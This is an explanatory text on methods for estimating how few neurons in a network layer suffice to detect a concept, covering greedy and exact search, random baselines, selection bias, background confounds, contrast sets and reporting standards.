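The quickest check is to drop each neuron in the set in turn and test the rest, which takes 20 tests for a top-20 set. If any 19 still reach the threshold, the count was too high. In the earlier example with two stripe neurons, a hoof neuron and a grassland neuron, two rankings each gave a count of three at a threshold of 95%. Dropping the duplicate stripe neuron from one list, or the grassland neuron from the other, leaves one stripe neuron and the hoof neuron, which are enough to reach the threshold.

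Removing neurons one at a time until every further removal fails produces a set with no single unnecessary neuron. A smaller set may still exist elsewhere in the layer. In the six-component network from Hadad and colleagues, a set from which nothing could be removed was twice the minimum size.

Greedy forward selection builds a second set from scratch, so it can pick neurons that the ranking placed low. If the ranking gave a set of 20 neurons and greedy selection reaches the threshold with 14, the minimum is at most 14. If greedy selection needs 20 or more, the researcher learns nothing new about the minimum, because this method can miss neurons that are useful only together.

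Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 units of a language-model layer in several ways and gave each ranking to the same linear probe. A greedy ranking gave higher accuracy than a ranking by the probe's own weights for small sets of neurons, but lower accuracy for large ones. One explanation they suggest is that greedy selection tries every possible set of one neuron, but a shrinking share of the possible sets as the size grows.

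Testing every smaller set shows whether the number is a true minimum, but this is practical only for very small counts. The table shows how long the tests take for a layer of 512 neurons at 1,000 tests per second. It covers only sets one neuron smaller, which is enough if adding neurons never lowers the score.

| Count to confirm | Sets to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | half a second |
| 3 | 130,816 | 2 minutes |
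| 4 | 22,238,720 | 6 hours |
| 5 | 2,829,877,120 | 33 days |

A count of one is the minimum as long as guessing doesn't reach the threshold. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, finds the best single neuron by training a logistic regression on each one, which is equivalent to using an exact solver and faster. The same method could check the counts of two that Agrawal and colleagues found for cars and people in AlexNet's last hidden layer after fine-tuning. If none of the 4,096 neurons reaches the threshold alone, two is the minimum for that probe and those images.

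Zhang and colleagues compared ranking with exhaustive search on their artificial clusters of points, using autoencoders with at most 32 features. Ranking by F1 almost matched the best score from exhaustive search but needed more features. For photographs and written reviews, they had too many features for an exhaustive search, so they compared only faster methods. Ranking by F1 needed the fewest features to reach a similar score with ReLU autoencoders, while sparse logistic regression needed the fewest with Top-K autoencoders. No fast method reliably gives the lowest count, so it is worth running several and reporting the smallest set found.

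### Exact solvers

For somewhat larger sets, an exact sparse-regression solver can sometimes prove that a set is the best of its size without testing every alternative. It solves

$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_a \ell\big(y_a,s(a)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2\quad\text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights } w_i,$$

where $\ell$ penalizes classification errors and $s(a)$ is the linear probe's score for image $a$. Let $f(S)$ be the lowest value of this sum that a probe can reach using only the neurons in $S$. The solver works in a loop:

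1. Calculate $f$ for one set.
2. Use the slope of $f$ at that set to construct a flat surface that is never above $f$ for any other set. (To define a slope, the solver treats membership of the set as a number between 0 and 1.)
3. Find the set for which all the surfaces so far allow the lowest value, and return to step 1 with that set.

The surfaces give a lower bound on the value of every set of $k$ neurons. When the best value found equals this bound, no other set of $k$ neurons can have a lower value.

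*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared such a solver with faster methods on language models. The comparison covered more than 100 properties of text, such as whether a file contains Python code. The table gives the average F1 on new text.

| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 5 neurons | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 |
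| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 |
| Difference in mean response | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Weights of a probe with an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 |
| Exact solver | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 |

At a threshold of 0.89, these averages give a count of 5 neurons for both the solver and the probe weights, 8 for the difference in means and more than 8 for mutual information. A simple ranking can therefore overstate the count even when its scores are within two points of the best.

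The exact solver did not always score highest, for three reasons. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues gave it only the 50 neurons per layer with the largest difference in mean response. They also stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger sets. Finally, its proof of optimality applies to the penalized loss on the training examples, while the table shows F1 on new ones.

The last limit applies even with unlimited time. An attribute count depends on a threshold for accuracy on new images, and a set with a slightly higher training loss may meet that threshold when the solver's set does not. The proof also applies only to linear probes. In an ablation test, the network's later layers combine the neurons' responses nonlinearly, so this kind of solver cannot identify the smallest set of neurons those layers need.

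The best features for a probe may also be the wrong ones for changing a network's output. Baker selected features of an image generator using several methods, then used each selection to remove objects from generated images. The score averaged the share of target images in which a classifier no longer recognized the object and the share of other images in which it still recognized the objects. With edit strength tuned for each method, the features chosen by a simple ranking scored 0.911 and those chosen by the exact solver scored 0.804. Baker used a single random seed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

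### Comparison with random neurons

A random-set baseline tests whether the ranking was useful. The researcher draws perhaps 100 random sets of $k$ neurons from the same layer, applies the same retraining or ablation to each, and compares their scores with that of the top-$k$ set. If the random sets do nearly as well, the evidence for the concept is spread widely through the layer, and the top-$k$ neurons hold little more of it than other neurons do.

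Nanda and colleagues found that a random 20% of the neurons in ResNet-50's last layer before the output, about 410 of 2,048, came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Accuracy varied little between five random draws. Random sets larger than about 20% of the layer also did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which the layer's responses vary most. If the 410 top-ranked neurons matched the full layer on this task, that would therefore be weak evidence for the ranking.

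The ranking is easier to judge with smaller sets. In the table from Gurnee and colleagues, eight random neurons scored 0.755, well below the 0.832 of the best single neuron. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers apparently drew the random neurons from a shortlist of the 1,024 in each layer with the largest difference in mean response. If the selected neurons come from several layers, the random sets should contain the same number from each layer, as in *NeuroActiSep*.

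The baseline also has to be specific to the concept. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, silenced a random half of one layer at a time in three small classifiers, trained on digits, Japanese characters and clothing. They repeated each test with 100 random selections, and the loss of accuracy differed greatly between categories. In one test on the character classifier, silencing half of the 64 filters in the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one character and 0.4 points on another. For the second character, a random 32 filters worked almost as well as all 64, so choosing the 32 by a ranking could not have done much better.

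Beating random sets does not show that a set is the smallest. Cao and colleagues, for example, compared each of their core sets with 100 random ones. If none of the 100 does better, a researcher can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all sets of that size would. But a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about $4\times10^{39}$ sets of 16, so even if only one in a billion were better, there would be about $4\times10^{30}$ better sets.

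Another baseline is the reversed ranking, which starts with the neurons rated least important. Antverg and Belinkov tried this in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In almost half of them, every ranking did better than a random order, which did better than every reversed ranking. In the others, one type of probe could score higher with a random or reversed ranking than another type did with its own ranking. A comparison between rankings is therefore fair only if they use the same type of probe.

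### Ranking and testing on the same images

Selection bias arises when a researcher uses the same images to choose the neurons and to test them. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons whose responses are independent noise, and the researcher ranks them by AUROC on 20 concept images and 20 contrast images. Their scores will average about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.09, but the best neuron will usually score about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, the attribute count on those 40 images would be one, although this neuron would do no better than guessing on new images.

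More images reduce the problem. With 1,000 images of each kind, the best of the noise neurons would score only about 0.55. Testing more neurons or searching through combinations of them makes the problem worse, because each additional candidate is another chance to match the labels by luck. The compute-heavy searches described above therefore need separate test images even more than a simple ranking does.

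The remedy is to rank the neurons on one set of images and test them on another, as Bau and colleagues did in their ski-resort test. If many examples come from one photograph, they all have to go in the same set. Baker, for example, divided images into small patches and held out 20% of the images rather than 20% of the patches.

The greedy removals in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* may have this bias. The researchers measured accuracy losses on a validation set with 200 photographs per scene. If the search used the same photographs as the final measurement, selection explains part of the loss of more than 40 points from removing ten neurons. Testing the removal of those ten neurons on new photographs would show how large that part is.

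Choosing a layer by its test score causes the same bias. For each property and model, Gurnee and colleagues reported the result from the best-scoring layer, out of as many as 32. This probably raised the scores in every row of the table, including the row for random neurons.

### Controls with meaningless labels

Researchers can check a whole procedure by shuffling the labels. They assign "zebra" and "not zebra" to the images at random, repeat every step, including the ranking, and test on new images whose labels are also random. Balanced accuracy should be about 50%. A clearly higher score means information is leaking from the test images, perhaps because they influenced the choice of neurons. Shuffling only after the ranking would miss this error.

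Antverg and Belinkov used a different control to measure how easily a probe memorizes. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, in both training and test sentences. A probe can learn such labels only by remembering individual words. They then calculated

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

One probe, which assumed that each unit's responses follow a bell curve, was often more accurate than the linear probe. But once the sets were large enough, its selectivity (a property of the probe, unrelated to a neuron's class selectivity) was lower in every combination tested, so some of its accuracy came from memorizing words.

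One way to check the number is to group categories at random and test the group as if it were a concept. In a collection of 100 categories, a researcher could combine ten unrelated ones, such as teapots, zebras and bridges. If 20 neurons identify this group about as well as 20 identify "animal", the layer can separate almost any grouping of categories with 20 neurons, and the researcher can learn little about "animal" from the count.

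### When the background stands in for the concept

A count can be low because the background identifies the concept. If every photograph of a ski resort contains snow and hardly any other photograph does, one neuron that responds to snow may be enough to reach the threshold. The count would then be one even if no neuron in the layer responded to ski lifts or skiers.

The neurons behind Bau and colleagues' ski-resort result detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which could also appear in a snowy village. Relying on them isn't exactly a mistake, since a scene is made up of its surroundings, but confusing the two scenes would barely lower the network's score on the researchers' test. If the network classified every image from 3 of the 364 contrast categories, all snowy scenes, as a ski resort, balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

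There are several ways to test for this:

- Choose contrast images with the same background, such as snowy villages without ski slopes.
- Keep the object but replace the background, then test the same neurons without ranking them again. If their score falls to chance, they were detecting the background.
- Remove the object but keep the background. If the neurons still identify the concept, they don't need the object.

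Żukowska and colleagues used the third kind of edit to supply replacement values for a vision transformer. Baker controlled for the background without editing any images. A segmentation program marked the object in each generated image, and the probe had to separate patches inside the marked area from patches outside it in the same images. Both kinds of patch shared a style and setting, so detecting a general "jungle" scene could not help the probe tell them apart. Baker also ranked the features using only the marked areas, then took the smallest set of top-ranked features that gave the probe 95% of the accuracy it reached with all the features.

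Cao and colleagues checked background neurons directly, using the petal and green-background groups behind ResNet-50's mistakes about bees. An earlier study had used automatic captions to link petals to these mistakes, but this showed only a correlation. Cao and colleagues silenced each group and looked for the photographs whose "bee" score fell most. These photographs contained petals or green backgrounds, which supports the interpretation of these neurons as petal and green-background neurons.

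New datasets are a weaker test, because they often have the same backgrounds as the old ones. For example, Bau and colleagues' airplane neuron also worked on ImageNet, whose photographs and categories were not part of the network's training. This shows that the neuron does not depend on one collection of photographs, but it may still depend on sky or runways, which are common in airplane pictures in any dataset.

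No research team cited so far repeated its single-concept neuron count on photographs with changed backgrounds. The published counts could therefore be too low for the objects themselves, and no one has measured how much they would change.

### Cars, wolves and the choice of contrast set

Suppose a neuron responds to all furry animals and nothing else. It separates dogs from cars with 100% balanced accuracy and dogs from wolves with 50%. If the contrast set is 95% cars and 5% wolves, it scores 97.5%, so at a threshold of 95% one neuron still appears to be enough to identify dogs. Including difficult images in the contrast set isn't enough if easy ones greatly outnumber them. Reporting a separate score for each contrast category would show that the neuron doesn't separate dogs from wolves.

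Gurnee and colleagues describe the same difficulty in choosing examples for a probe meant to find a "politician" neuron. If the contrast set contains random words, a neuron that responds to people in general may do well. Using only the names of people who are not politicians rules out that neuron, but one that responds to anything political may do just as well.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the contrast examples can matter in a language model. They scored short descriptions of what activates learned features related to a word's first letter. On a sample with equal numbers of words from each group, "contains the letter" had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for "starts with the letter". On the whole vocabulary, all the descriptions they compared scored between 0.55 and 0.65, so the balanced sample had made a broad description look much better than it was.

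In a separate test on Imagenette photographs, the contrast set also included artificial points unlike any real photograph. As these points received more weight, the error on the real photographs rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU features and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K features. Even contrast examples that are easy to reject can therefore change which features are selected and how well those features work.

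These results concern descriptions and errors, not attribute counts. None of the image studies covered so far counted the neurons needed to tell one concept, such as dogs, from distant categories and then from similar ones. The expected increase for similar categories is plausible, but those studies did not measure its size.

### Layers, architectures and training seeds

The layer that gives the lowest count depends on the kind of concept. In Bau and colleagues' VGG-16, neurons in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier. Objects are therefore likely to need fewer neurons in the last layer, while some parts may need fewer in an earlier one. Meyes and colleagues found that the importance of each layer also varied between digits. Accuracy on 2 and 7 depended mainly on the third convolutional layer, while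 accuracy on 1, 8 and 9 depended more evenly on all three.

The share of neurons needed also depends on the layer's width. Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with fewer neurons in the last layer before the output. When that layer had only eight neurons, matching the full layer took about 90% or more of them. Reporting a count only as a share of the layer is therefore misleading when comparing layers of different widths.

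Two networks can also need different numbers of neurons when their layers are equally wide. The table compares Nanda and colleagues' earlier figures for ResNet-50 with those for Wide ResNet-50-2, a variant with more filters in its internal layers. Each figure is the approximate number of randomly chosen neurons needed to reach 90% of the ceiling. Both networks have 2,048 neurons in the layer tested.

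| Image collection | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 205 | 102 |
| Pets | 205 | 102 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 410 |
| Flowers | 1,638 | 1,024 |

Architecture may not explain the whole difference, because training also has a large effect. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand small changes to its input images designed to cause errors needed far fewer random neurons than a normally trained one. Vision transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet also tended to need fewer. None of these figures is the number of neurons needed for a single concept.

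Training the same network twice from different random starting weights gives two different sets of neurons. For autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues repeated each training run on artificial data with 10 seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The seed substantially affected the score, even for the best single feature, although the overall trends stayed the same. A researcher who reports only the best seed will tend to understate the count.

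There is less evidence for classifiers themselves. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting weights, but used them to test whether a neuron's properties predict which scene its removal harms most. None of the single-concept counts reported so far for image classifiers includes a range across training seeds. A difference between 35 filters for bicycles and 40 for buses in one AlexNet could disappear or reverse in another copy trained from different starting weights.

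### What to report with a count

Two counts are comparable only if both reports state:

- the concept, the contrast set and the number of images in each contrast category;
- the network, its training data, the layer, the number of neurons in that layer and the number of training seeds;
- the readout (a probe or ablation), including how response maps became single numbers or what replaced silenced responses;
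- the ranking or search method and every set size tested;
- the score, its value at chance, the ceiling and the threshold;
- which images served for ranking, choosing $k$ and final testing, with a range for the count;
- the scores of random sets of the same size;
- the strongest check for a smaller set, and the result of any test with changed backgrounds.
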